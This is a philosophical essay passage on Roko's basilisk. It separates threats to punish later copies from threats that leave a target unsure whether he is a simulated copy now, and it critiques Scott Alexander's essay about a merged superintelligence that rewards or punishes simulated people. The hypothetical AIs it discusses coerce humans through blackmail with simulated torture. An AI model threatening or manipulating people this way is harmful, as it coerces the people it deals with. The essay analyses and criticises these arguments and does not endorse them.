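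In discussions of the basilisk, people often run together two different things that an AI might do with simulations.

The AI might copy the target after he makes his choice and punish the copy for that choice. Tom Chivers describes the threat this way in *The AI Does Not Hate You*, which *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* quotes, and says the copy "would essentially be you". A selfish target has reason to fear the threat only if he accepts something like this, because he knows that he is the original and will be dead or elsewhere when the torture starts. RationalWiki goes too far in concluding that the whole argument is meaningless if the copy is somebody else. An altruist may still care about the copy as a hostage, and the AI may find the original target still alive.

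The AI might instead make a self-locating threat, as Armstrong's AI does, by running copies of the target that are making the choice now. The target needn't identify with any copy for the threat to work, because if he is one, the pain will be his own. According to RationalWiki, Roko's post didn't use this idea, although Armstrong had published it five months earlier.

| | Punishing a copy later | Doubt about being a copy now |
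|---|---|---|
| What the copy experiences before any punishment | Remembering a choice already made | Making the choice |
| What a selfish target must believe | That the copy's pain will be his | That he can't tell whether he is a copy |
| Must he identify with copies? | Yes | No |

On MetaFilter, one participant asked why he should care if a deranged AI tortured a future copy of him, since the copy wouldn't be him. Another answered that he couldn't know whether he was the original. This reply replaces the threat to a future copy with a threat to the first participant himself, who might already be a copy. He may still be right about copies made later.

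The replacement is harder to carry out without a message. Armstrong's AI can start its copies five minutes before the decision, but someone deciding how much to give to charity may take years, and the AI would have to simulate those years or invent memories of them. A third participant doubted that a malevolent AI would simulate 35 years of his dull life before starting the torture. But it would need to delay the torture in some such way, because a copy already in pain would know it was a copy, and the threat relies on the copy being unsure. An ordinary donor, unlike Dave, has also not been told that copies exist, so his credence that he is one should start much lower.

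### Alexander's April Fools' essay

Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed* uses simulation in both ways. He published it on April Fools' Day 2018, during Passover, and begins by joking that atheists should speculate about God only on that day, when they can say they were kidding. In a note at the top, he warns that reading the essay may increase God's ability to blackmail you. It is hard to tell how much of the argument he believes, but the steps are clear enough to assess.

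Alexander supposes that every mathematically consistent universe exists and that many of them produce superintelligences. These superintelligences can't communicate across universes, but they can trade acausally. To avoid endless separate trades, they all adopt the average of their values and so become, in effect, a single being. He argues that this being would want what is best for everyone, which makes its will identical to the moral law.

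The being can't intervene in a universe like ours, but it can simulate a thousand copies of a person at the moment of death. The person's life then continues in a world the being controls, where it can reward good behavior or discourage bad. People who predicted this would have a reason to be good. Alexander calls the being a sort of Roko's basilisk that demands only that people behave decently.

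The merger lets Alexander answer the objection from many threateners, since all the possible punishers have agreed on one demand. But this answer fails if the merger does. A superintelligence that wants paperclips brings that goal into the average, and Alexander reaches morality only by supposing that the members give extra weight to the weak and that everyone willing to join counts. His argument also lacks a first step for humans, who can't model any of the superintelligences the way the superintelligences can model each other. He suggests only that people try to become as much like the merged being as they can.

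The copies made at death matter to a selfish person only if he identifies with them. Alexander suggests that two exact copies might share a single consciousness, so a superintelligence could move most of a person into its simulation by running enough copies and then altering them. A commenter objected that an atom-for-atom replica on the moon would then instantly make the person on Earth half as conscious. Alexander doesn't need a theory this strange, because if Parfit is right about survival, copies made at the moment of death continue the dying person's life in the way that matters, however many there are. An animalist would still say that the person has died and that the copies who receive the reward are other people.

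Alexander adds in an aside that we may already be in one of the being's simulations. Some superintelligence might be testing which combinations of values make good bargaining partners. If so, kindness to a beggar here could persuade distant minds to be kinder to minds like ours. An animalist can't dismiss this as easily, because it concerns where he is now and doesn't require him to think that any copy is him. But he has received no message from the simulators, and his only reason to think they exist is Alexander's chain of assumptions. Alexander admits that he still needs to think this part through.
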